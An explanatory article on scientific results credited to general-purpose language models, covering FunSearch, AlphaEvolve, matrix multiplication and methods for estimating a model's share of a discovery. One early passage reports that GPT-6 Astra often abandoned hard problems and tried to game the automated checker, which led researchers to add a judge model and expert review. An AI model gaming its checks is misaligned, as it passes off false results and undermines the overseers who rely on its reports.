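# Scientific discoveries credited to general-purpose language models, 2024 to 2026

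## What it means to credit a discovery to a general-purpose language model

Between 2024 and 2026, companies and university researchers announced new results in mathematics, computer science and biology that they had obtained with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results include faster ways to multiply matrices, a counterexample to a nearly 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, biological hypotheses that laboratories later tested and, in November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had built the models specifically for these tasks.

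Developers offer such results as evidence that general AI benefits science. When OpenAI (2026) announced its geometry proof, for example, it argued that the same abilities would be useful in biology, physics and medicine. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of each result came from the model rather than from the software around it, the people involved and earlier research.

### General-purpose models and specialised systems

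A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines it mathematically as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. To write an answer, the computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and applies the function again. Training adjusts the function's numerical parameters to improve its predictions. Because the drawing is random, the same question can get a different answer each time. Researchers call one complete answer a sample.

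A general-purpose language model is trained on broad text and code and can be used for many tasks. A specialised system is an AI system built and trained for one scientific task or a narrow family of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which looks for matrix multiplication algorithms, are both specialised. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a later system that used proposals from the company's general-purpose Gemini models to work on the same matrix problem and dozens of others.

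The boundary between general-purpose and specialized models is blurry in practice. After the broad training, developers usually train a model further, and much of that later training rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming, which a program can check. Even some early systems used models with extra training in one area. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used an off-the-shelf model called Codey for their program-search system, FunSearch. They did not train Codey on their own problems, but Google had already given it extra training on a large body of code. OpenAI contrasts the model behind its geometry proof with systems trained specifically for mathematics, but that contrast does not show how much mathematics the model's training contained. "General-purpose" describes the range of a model's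 uses, and a model can keep that range after a great deal of mathematical training.

### The contributors to a result

A language model by itself only continues text. To do research with one, people run it inside a scaffold (Liu and others say "harness"), which is software that prompts the model, stores results, runs tools and coordinates several copies. A model that runs in a loop inside this software, where it can plan, use tools and act on the results, is called an agent.

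Many scaffolds contain a search loop. The simplest kind asks the model the same question repeatedly. Evolutionary search keeps the best candidates, asks the model for variants of them, scores the variants and repeats. An evaluator, which is a program that automatically scores or rejects each candidate, runs during the search. If the task is to find a large set of points with no three in a line, the evaluator counts the points and checks that no three are in a line. Someone has to write this program first, which means turning a scientific question into one whose answers a computer can score.

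Evaluators are also easier to fool than they seem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents 30 problems, 29 of them open, that ask for a simple combinatorial rule behind a given family of polynomials or identities. A five-stage checker tests the answers. When a problem looked too hard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra frequently stopped working on it and tried to game the checker. Cainelli and colleagues therefore added a second model to judge the answers that pass the checker, and they still want an expert to review any that pass both.

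People also contribute to these discoveries. They choose the problem, perhaps with a good sense of what models can do, and they may supply expert guidance, meaning mathematical or scientific ideas during the work, as distinct from choosing the problem or checking the answer. They also decide which outputs to publish, and readers who see only the successes cannot tell how many failures there were. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) gives an unusually open account of who did what. Anthropic's Claude produced the ideas, the proofs and the verification code. The human author picked the problems, decided when to abandon them, ran every computation, enforced the checks and caught a substantial number of errors. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs about Banach spaces, similarly concludes that model-generated proof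 search can already give serious results when people choose the problems, verify and repair the proofs, and write them up.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, points out that labels such as "AI-proved" hide all this. It also distinguishes the origin of an idea from its verification. If a model supplied the key lemma, the lemma remains an AI contribution however carefully a person checks it.

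Earlier literature also contributes to a discovery, but its role is easy to overlook because much of it is already in the training text. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles for the field, warns that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result. It asks mathematicians to actively look for and credit the sources that made the result possible.

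### Lean and formalisation

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, a kind of checking that laboratory science lacks. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, does this with a small core program, so a reader needs to trust that core and not the much larger software around it. Formalisation is the translation of a statement and its proof from ordinary mathematical prose into such a language. Most Lean work builds on Mathlib, a shared library that covers much of an undergraduate mathematics degree and many more advanced topics. Computers can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read line by line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers over the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof and found every step valid.

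Such a check establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what the original question meant. For some problems, mathematicians also want more than correctness. For the problems that Cainelli and colleagues collected, Lean could certify that a rule reproduces the polynomials in every case, and an expert could still reject the rule as an arbitrary assignment that explains nothing. A Lean certificate also does not show who or what had the idea.

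### Four ways to estimate the model's share

An ablation is an experiment that removes or weakens one part of a system to measure what that part contributed. Researchers can swap in a weaker model, or keep the model and remove the scaffold. Liu reports a comparison close to the second kind. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro in its ordinary web interface gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, a scaffold in which one agent writes proofs and another referees them, gave a correct one in 44 minutes. This suggests that the scaffold matters, though Liu helped to develop Rethlas and selected the examples, and the two runs used different versions of the model and perhaps different amounts of computing. The result of an ablation also applies only to the system tested. Liu recommends an older multi-agent scaffold called Danus for weaker models but warns that it limits stronger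 ones, so removing it could worsen a weaker model's results and improve a stronger model's.

A baseline is a simpler or older method run on the same problem for comparison. If random search with the same computing budget finds the same answer, the answer did not need a language model. If the baseline fails, that shows only that this method failed at that budget. The comparison is much more informative if only one thing differs between the runs. Cainelli and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra two hours on each of their problems and got no solution that passed both the checker and the judge. OpenAI used internal models and its own scaffold to produce proposed solutions to 21 problems, and Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of those solutions genuine. The gap is striking, but both the models and the scaffold differed, and outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's side of the comparison.

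The attempt count is the number of problems or runs tried, including those that failed. Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems, matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. Aletheia, a research agent from the same company, worked through 700 problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and, by Liu's account, solved four open ones on its own. These figures do not rank the two systems, because the problems and the standards of success differed. Reporting the count corrects for selective publication. Four proofs are equally valid whether they took five attempts or 700, but 700 attempts justify a much lower expectation of success on the next one. The count covers the model, scaffold and people together, so it does not show which of them produced the results.

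The remaining check is to search for the idea in earlier work. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, one of which, number 397, matched a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A match like this shows that the result is old, but not whether the model recalled the solution or worked it out afresh. Finding no match is less conclusive, because the source may be unpublished or may be in another field under another name. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result is clear evidence that the discovery is new and was not retrieved from training data. This seems right for the record-breaking object itself, since no text could have contained it, but the method that produced it may still be familiar.

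### One success in a million

Suppose that one sample in a million from some model solves a problem, that the samples are independent, and that an evaluator catches every success and rejects every failure. Each sample fails with probability 0.999999. A million samples all fail with probability 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, which comes to about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For a small success rate *p* and a budget of *N* samples, the general formula is

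$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

The budget is realistic. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples for FunSearch.

The model determines *p* and the budget determines *N*. The chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on their product, so a tenfold increase in either raises it from 63% to 99.995%. If *p* is ten times lower, the chance falls to just under 10%, and taking ten million samples restores it to 63%. A larger budget can therefore make up for a weaker model over a wide range, but not for a model whose success rate is zero or close to it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports both cases on a set of programming-contest problems. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of them with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models solved none even with 10,000, possibly because their training included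 less code.

The formula leaves out the evaluator only because the example assumes a perfect one. Without an evaluator, the million answers still have a 63% chance of including a correct one, but a person who picks an answer at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, the same as if the model had run once. Reading a hundred answers raises that chance to about one in ten thousand. An evaluator that makes mistakes helps only partly. If it wrongly accepts one in a thousand incorrect answers, it passes about a thousand of them for every correct one, and someone has to sort through the results.

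Brown and colleagues call the two halves of this coverage (does any sample succeed?) and precision (can anyone tell which?). To estimate coverage they generate *N* samples for a problem, count the *C* correct ones, and compute the chance that *k* samples drawn from the pool include at least one of those:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

They then average over problems. On a set of mathematics word problems, the coverage of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When the system had to choose its own final answer, by majority vote or by a learned scoring model, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among its 10,000 samples, but most of the time the selection method did not find it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats coverage and selection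 as separate resources, with extra samples adding only to coverage. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same plateau. It also found, in a blinded audit, that only a small fraction of the selected solutions with the right numerical answer had a defensible derivation.

The model's share of the 63% chance of success could be measured by how far the chance falls when the model is replaced with one that never succeeds. It falls to zero. Removing the evaluator instead, or cutting the budget to a single sample, lowers it to one in a million. By this measure the model, the evaluator and the budget each account for practically 100% of the success, for a total of about 300%. Shares add up to 100% when parts contribute separately, as when two people pick apples into one basket, but here each part is useless without the others. If a system contains two models and either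 would have been enough, removing one does not change the chance of success, so an ablation of each in turn gives both a share of zero. Credit can be split equally among the necessary parts to make the total 100%, but this is a convention that no experiment could confirm.

Unlike the samples in the example, those in an evolutionary search are not independent. Each prompt contains strong candidates from earlier rounds, so the chance of success can rise as the search proceeds. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also cites several studies in which the result of running more copies of a model depended on the scaffold and on how diverse the agents were, as well as on their number. In such systems, *p* depends on the setup of the search as well as on the model.

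## How FunSearch found new cap sets by evolving short programs

FunSearch is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the program variants. Romera-Paredes and colleagues published it online in December 2023, and *Nature* printed the paper in January 2024. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (2023), Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes described the work as the first discovery made with a language model on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics. FunSearch's model is now several generations old, and mathematicians have since beaten its best-known bound. But the team also reported experiments in which they removed or replaced parts of the system, and these give an idea of what the model contributed.

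### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points in an *n*-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The grid's points are all the lists of *n* numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every position, their entries are either all equal or all different. In one dimension the only points are 0, 1 and 2, which form a line, so a cap set has at most two points. In two dimensions there are nine points, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Any fifth point would complete a line, as 02 does with 00 and 01. The largest possible sizes in dimensions 1 to 4 are 2, 4, 9 and 20.

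Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points and about seven million lines, far too many for a computer to try every subset. The larger question is how fast the maximum grows. If the largest cap set in dimension *n* has $c_n$ points, the growth rate is

$$C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on *C*, because joining every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension. For example, the 20-point cap set in dimension 4 shows that *C* is at least $20^{1/4}$, or about 2.11. In 2017 Jordan Ellenberg, who later worked on FunSearch, and Dion Gijswijt proved that *C* is at most 2.756.

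### The skeleton and the search loop

FunSearch looks for a program that builds a cap set, and people write most of that program in advance. The fixed part, called the skeleton, goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line with two points already in the set, so the result is a valid cap set whatever the order. The function `evaluate` returns the set's size. The model rewrites only the function `priority`, which takes a point and returns a number.

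At the start, `priority` returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. In two dimensions it adds 00 and 01, skips 02, adds 10 and 11 and skips the rest, which gives the best possible four points. In *n* dimensions it adds the $2^n$ points that contain no 2. The human-written code alone therefore gets 8 of a possible 9 points in dimension 3, 16 of 20 in dimension 4 and 256 in dimension 8, where the best known cap set had 496. The search has to find larger cap sets by improving the order in which the skeleton considers points.

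In each round, the software picks two priority functions from its database and copies them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`. It then adds the first line of a new function, `priority_v2`, and the model writes the body, producing four versions for each prompt. The evaluator runs the skeleton with each new function and discards any that crash, take more than 30 seconds or use too much memory. The others go into the database with their scores, and later prompts can include them.

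Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose Codey, a fast model from Google's PaLM 2 family, over a slower but better one because the search needed about a million samples. A typical run used 15 copies of the model and about 150 evaluators in parallel.

A loop like this can get stuck on variants of one mediocre program. To prevent that, the database keeps ten separate populations, called islands, and takes both programs in a prompt from the same island. Every four hours the software empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs with identical results into clusters and picks cluster *i*, with score $s_i$, with probability

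$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

*T* starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then returns to 0.1. Even at 0.1, one extra point in the score multiplies a cluster's odds of selection by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Selection therefore strongly favours the highest-scoring clusters, and most of the variety comes from the islands. Within a cluster, the software is more likely to pick shorter programs.

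### A cap set of 512 points

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. Only four of 140 runs, or one in 35, reached that size. If each run sampled about a million programs, FunSearch generated an average of about 35 million programs per success.

The team then read the winning function and found that a point's priority depended heavily on whether its entries at mirrored positions matched. This let them write out the whole 512-point set by hand as four groups of 128 points. The set was new, but its construction closely resembled that of the Hill cap, a 112-point set from 1973 that is the largest possible cap set in dimension 6. The similarity does not show whether the idea came from the model's training text.

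The new set did not improve the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets. It gives a bound of $512^{1/8} \approx 2.181$, which is below both the 2.195 that follows from the Hill cap and the record at the time, 2.2180. A different search improved that record.

### A symmetry in the code

The best bounds at the time came from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set of the kind FunSearch looked for consists of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s. All the lists have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three lists must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a nonzero number. The more lists the set contains, the better the bound. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) describes FunSearch as finding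 better admissible sets for a framework that Yves Edel and Fred Tyrrell had already developed.

The team again wrote a skeleton and let the model rewrite the priority function. For lists of length 12 with seven nonzero entries, three of five runs found a full set of 792 lists, one for each possible choice of positions for the nonzero entries. This raised the lower bound on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

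When the researchers read one of the successful functions, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within a group did not change the priority. To see the pattern more clearly, they ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for lists that had a high priority but did not end up in the set. They then checked that the set itself had the same symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of full sets of this size have this symmetry, yet all three successful runs found one that did.

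The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and rewrote the skeleton to look only for those. One of seven symbols can then represent each group of three positions, which cuts the number of candidate lists of length 24 from $3^{24}$, about 282 billion, to $7^8$, about 5.8 million. Team member Alex Novikov recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the search quickly found much larger sets after this change. The largest had 237,984 lists and raised the bound to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total improvement came after people had found the symmetry and built it into the search.

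Google DeepMind correctly advertised the result as the largest improvement in 20 years, but there had been only one other in that time. According to Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), the lower bound was 2.2101 in 1994 and 2.2174 in 2004, and Tyrrell's own improvement to 2.2180 was the first in nearly two decades. FunSearch added 0.0022, which closed about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound.

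*X-evolve* (2025), another system that combines a language model with evolutionary search, later raised the record to 2.2203 with longer lists. Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175 in September 2026. In November, Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, used a new kind of construction to prove a bound of 2.2292, raising the record by more than three times as much as FunSearch had.

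### Packing bins

The team also applied FunSearch to online bin packing, in which a program must put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item before the next arrives. FunSearch started from best fit, a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it.

The percentages below show how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum calculated with all the items known in advance. On the smallest of four standard benchmark sets, best fit used 5.81% more bins than this minimum and the evolved rule 5.30% more. On the largest set, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. The margin was much wider for simulated items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a common model for computing jobs. With 5,000 of these items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than the minimum and the evolved rule 0.68% more. With 100,000, the figures were 3.79%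 and 0.03%. All ten runs on the Weibull data beat both best fit and first fit, another standard rule.

The evolved rules are easy to understand. In the benchmark sets, a bin holds 150 units and no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 units is wasted. Best fit often leaves such gaps. The evolved rules use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left. However, FunSearch tuned its rules on items from the same distribution as the test items, while best fit and first fit are fixed. Part of its margin over them probably comes from this tuning, but the comparison cannot show how much.

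### What the ablations measured

For the ablations, the team ran each version five times on symmetric admissible sets. Each list in these sets has 15 entries, ten of them nonzero, and a full set has 3,003 lists. Because the sets were symmetric, every version benefited from the symmetry that people had found earlier.

| Version | Runs that found all 3,003 lists |
|---|---|
| FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
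| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: every prompt contains only the starting program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes code that outputs the whole ordered list of candidates | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to rank the versions. If two versions were equally good and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would belong to the first version 22% of the time by chance. The set sizes are more informative, and from them the team concludes that the skeleton and the evolution of prompts are particularly critical. Without evolution, the same model answered the starting prompt repeatedly and did not find a full set within a couple of million samples.

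The last row of the table comes closest to isolating the model's contribution, because the team replaced the model with a program that inserted, deleted and changed operations at random, but kept the same skeleton, evaluator and database. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, obtained exact figures for FunSearch's best run. The human-written starting function fell 1,161 lists short of a full set, so it already found 61% of them. FunSearch reached 84% after 840 samples from the model, 98% after 88,548, and the full set after 1.73 million. Random edits never got beyond 92%, even with more than 50 million programs, over 500 times as many as the model needed to pass that level. In the terms of the one-in-a-million example, a larger budget *N* did not make up for the lower success rate *p*.

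This is good evidence that the model mattered, but it compares the model with only one kind of random edit. The researchers could see the best evolved programs when they designed the edits, and they still kept finding operations they had to add by hand. Their list contains arithmetic and standard numerical functions but no comparisons or if-statements, which make up most of the evolved function that produced a full set. A richer set of edits might have done better, but people would have had to design it for the problem, and the model made that work unnecessary.

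The choice of language model had a smaller effect. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, found no full set, but its sets were large enough to beat the best growth bound known before FunSearch. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a mathematics paper based partly on FunSearch experiments, similarly reports that more expensive models gave no consistent benefit and that the total cost was about $10. FunSearch needed a model that could write sensible variants of a short Python function, and several models could do this.

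### Conventional solvers

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a program that searches for yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of constraints. Tyrrell had used one for the previous record. For each size of admissible set, the team split the problem into 1,024 parts and ran the solver on each part for at least 50 hours. Without extra help, the solver found the full set for length 9 but not for length 10, while FunSearch succeeded up to length 12. The solver reached length 11 with extra constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, and FunSearch reached length 15 with the symmetry.

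FunSearch clearly did better than the solver in the comparison without extra help, but that result does not show how much the language model contributed. FunSearch also searches for short programs instead of setting each variable separately, which suits problems whose solutions have a regular structure. The comparison at length 15 is less fair because FunSearch used symmetry and the solver did not. Symmetry reduces the number of candidates for any method, so a solver restricted to symmetric sets might also have got further.

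### Davis's criticism

Fawzi and Romera Paredes ended their announcement by raising the prospect of extending FunSearch to "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges". Davis considered the excitement unwarranted. FunSearch works only for problems with a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress and a skeleton with one replaceable part, and Davis saw essentially no reason to expect it to help with such challenges. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, adds that people had to write new code for every problem. The *Nature* paper lists the same three conditions and gives theorem proving as an example that does not meet them, so this criticism applies to the publicity more than to the paper.

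People contributed a great deal through the skeleton. In his lecture slides *FunSearch*, co-author Omar Fawzi (2026) calls a good skeleton crucial because it spares the model from writing routine code and guarantees a valid cap set. The ablation supports this. Davis wondered whether a more sophisticated skeleton would work better. The team had tried letting the priority depend on the points already chosen and found no improvement.

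Davis mainly argues that the model's role was shallow. According to Davis, the model never saw the rest of the program and nobody told it what the problem was, so even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no chance to use it. The claim that nobody told the model the problem is slightly too strong, because the function it rewrote in the cap set runs had a one-line description that mentioned the cap set. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis's argument. They think the model does not use much context and is best seen as a source of varied, valid programs with occasional interesting ideas. Switching models also had only a small effect, which fits the argument because a search that relied on deep mathematical understanding should have gained more from a stronger model.

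The language model's role was shallow but may still have been necessary. Davis acknowledges that FunSearch improved far faster than random edits, and the 50-million-program plateau suggests that speed was not the only difference. The model's knowledge of how people write code helped the search, even if its knowledge of cap sets did not.

Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for discovering the symmetry and FunSearch the rest. The published accounts do not support such a precise division, or even crediting one person, since the team describes the observation as joint. People recognised the symmetry, checked it and saw how to use it. But the search had produced a rare symmetric set all three times, in code that people could read, before anyone knew to look for one.

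Davis also asked whether the team had tried FunSearch on other problems and left out the failures. The paper covers cap sets, bin packing and two other problems in combinatorics and information theory, on which FunSearch improved some records and matched others. The paper gives the number of runs for the main results but not the number of problems the team tried, so the four successes are weak evidence about how often the method works.

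Davis's forecast has held up less well than the analysis. In January 2024, Davis thought FunSearch was one of the most niche and least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. About seventeen months later, in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) described Google DeepMind's next system as an extension of the same basic idea, with successes on thirteen mathematical problems. In 2026, Omar Fawzi described the approach as very widely used.

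## How AlphaEvolve improves algorithms and mathematical constructions

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop but works on whole files of code and uses much stronger models. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025 with results on matrix multiplication, more than 50 mathematical problems and the company's own computing systems. A November 2025 study of 67 problems also covers failures and the effect of expert advice, so it shows more clearly what people contributed.

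### One round of the loop

The user supplies a working program and a function called `evaluate`, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. Special comments mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest of the program stays fixed, like the skeleton in FunSearch. The starting code can be as simple as a function that returns a constant.

In each round, the software takes one program from its database to improve and several others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and instructions. Users can add a description of the problem, equations or whole research papers. A model can also suggest instructions for the prompt, and the software evolves these in a separate database.

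The model outputs a diff, a list of edits that each quote a passage of the current program and give its replacement. This lets it change several distant parts of a long file without rewriting the rest. The edits come from two general-purpose models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly generates many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones.

AlphaEvolve tests each new program in stages, starting with small, easy tests and moving on to harder ones only if the program does well. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity, in a separate call. AlphaEvolve then adds the scored program to its database, which combines FunSearch's islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each of many kinds.

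Google DeepMind summarises the changes from FunSearch roughly as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One function, up to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
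| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, background and detailed feedback |
| Scores | One | Several |

The white paper also claims that AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language. It describes an experiment outside Python, in which AlphaEvolve edited a circuit for a Google chip in Verilog, a language for hardware design. Davis missed this example and doubted the claim, having found only experiments in Python.

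### Programs that search

Davis found it remarkable that AlphaEvolve used thousands of samples where FunSearch had used millions, and wanted to know how the team had achieved this. Part of the reason is probably that, for most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object, while FunSearch's cap set programs build one directly. Each AlphaEvolve program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time to improve it, for example 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds.

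Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one slow call to the model can start a conventional search that takes little computing power and covers millions of candidates. The final object often comes from a chain of these search programs, where early programs make large improvements and later ones fine-tune the result.

The model designs the search and ordinary computation carries out most of it, so a thousand samples can involve billions of candidates. AlphaEvolve can therefore use fewer samples without searching less.

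### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it requires more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 in total, where the usual method needs 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 multiplications and works for matrices of complex numbers.

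Removing one multiplication matters because the saving compounds when a computer repeatedly splits a large matrix into blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix splits into 4×4 arrangements five times, which takes $48^5$ multiplications instead of $49^5$, about 10% fewer. For an *n*×*n* matrix, the number of multiplications grows as about $n^{2.792}$ instead of $n^{2.807}$. The 56-year-old record that AlphaEvolve broke is for methods that can be applied to blocks in this way. According to a footnote in the white paper, people already knew other ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those work only when the entries are not themselves blocks.

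Each such method corresponds to a way of writing a fixed 16×16×16 table of numbers, the tensor *T*, as a sum of simple terms:

$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_r\otimes v_r\otimes w_r.$$

Each term stands for one multiplication. The 16 numbers in $u_r$ are weights for adding up the entries of the first matrix, and those in $v_r$ do the same for the second. The method multiplies the two sums, and $w_r$ gives how much of the product to add to each entry of the result. A method with 48 multiplications is a list of 2,304 numbers that reproduces all 4,096 entries of *T*, which a computer can check exactly.

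The language models improved a program that searches for those 2,304 numbers, rather than writing the numbers themselves. People supplied a standard version, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty for large values and a growing pressure towards whole and half numbers, among other things. People had prepared for that pressure by having the evaluator round every entry to a whole or half number, so that the result was exact, and by asking in the prompt for solutions close to such numbers. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

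The team tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known number of multiplications in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in two, including 6×6 matrices, where it needed 156 multiplications and the record was 153. Most of the results, including the 48-multiplication one, came from a simple starting program. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to that program.

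Davis, who stresses that he is not an expert on the subject, doubts that the 48-multiplication method has much practical value. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones. By Davis's count, the method therefore needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, depending on how many of the 48 are complex. Theorists also have methods whose operation count grows as only about $n^{2.37}$, although Davis notes that these are completely impractical. His objection to the use of complex numbers is fair for small real matrices, but the white paper claimed the record only for complex ones.

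### Comparison with AlphaTensor

In 2022, Google DeepMind published results from AlphaTensor, an earlier system specialised for the same problem and trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. AlphaTensor found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but the method works only in an arithmetic where the numbers are just 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The 47 and the 48 are therefore records for different problems. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not get below 49.

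Of the 54 sizes listed in the white paper, AlphaTensor held the best previous result for only two, and AlphaEvolve matched both. Mathematicians and conventional search programs had set the 14 records that AlphaEvolve broke, so AlphaTensor was not the strongest competitor.

For ordinary numbers, a system built on general-purpose models did at least as well as its specialised predecessor, and better on the best-known case. It is hard to attribute this to generality, because AlphaEvolve is almost three years newer and the white paper does not compare the two systems at equal computing budgets. The program that found the 48-multiplication algorithm was also specialised, though a general-purpose model had improved it.

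AlphaEvolve's clearer advantage is that people could apply it to other problems by writing a new evaluator and starting program. AlphaTensor's range is much narrower, although the white paper cites a 2025 paper that used it to optimise quantum circuits. Davis reports that Google DeepMind had conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end that the company could not extend beyond matrix multiplication, but that seems too strong given the work on quantum circuits.

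### The first set of mathematical problems

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The true maximum could be as high as 868.

The proof is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The distance between any two of the points is at least as large as the distance from the origin to any point. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two points, the side between the points is therefore at least as long as each of the other two, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees. Two spheres that touch the central one must be at least 60 degrees apart to avoid overlapping. Because the coordinates are whole numbers, a computer can check this without rounding errors.

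Davis questions how much the extra sphere matters, since it closes only 0.36% of the gap between 592 and 868. The previous record came from a study of symmetry that also gave new arrangements in 10 and 14 dimensions, and Davis thinks that approach is more likely to be fruitful. The white paper doesn't give a comparable explanation of why 593 spheres fit.

The kissing problem was one of more than 50 in the first set. The mathematicians Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Jordan Ellenberg suggested problems and advised on how to formulate them. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 75% of the set, improved on it in 20%, and fell short in about 5%. Many of the matched results may be impossible to improve. Some of the improvements were tiny. For example, AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound for a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

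At least one of the 13 published improvements was not a record. AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 in a problem about how early a function and its Fourier transform can both change sign for the last time. Other mathematicians had already reached 0.32831, according to Georgiev and colleagues. The evaluator had worked correctly, but the team had compared the result with an outdated baseline.

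Several of the real records did not last long. The table gives their history up to November 2025.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far differences can outnumber sums in sets of integers (higher is better) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1731, by mathematicians using methods close to the older ones |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.9016 by Boyer and Li, then 0.961 by AlphaEvolve |
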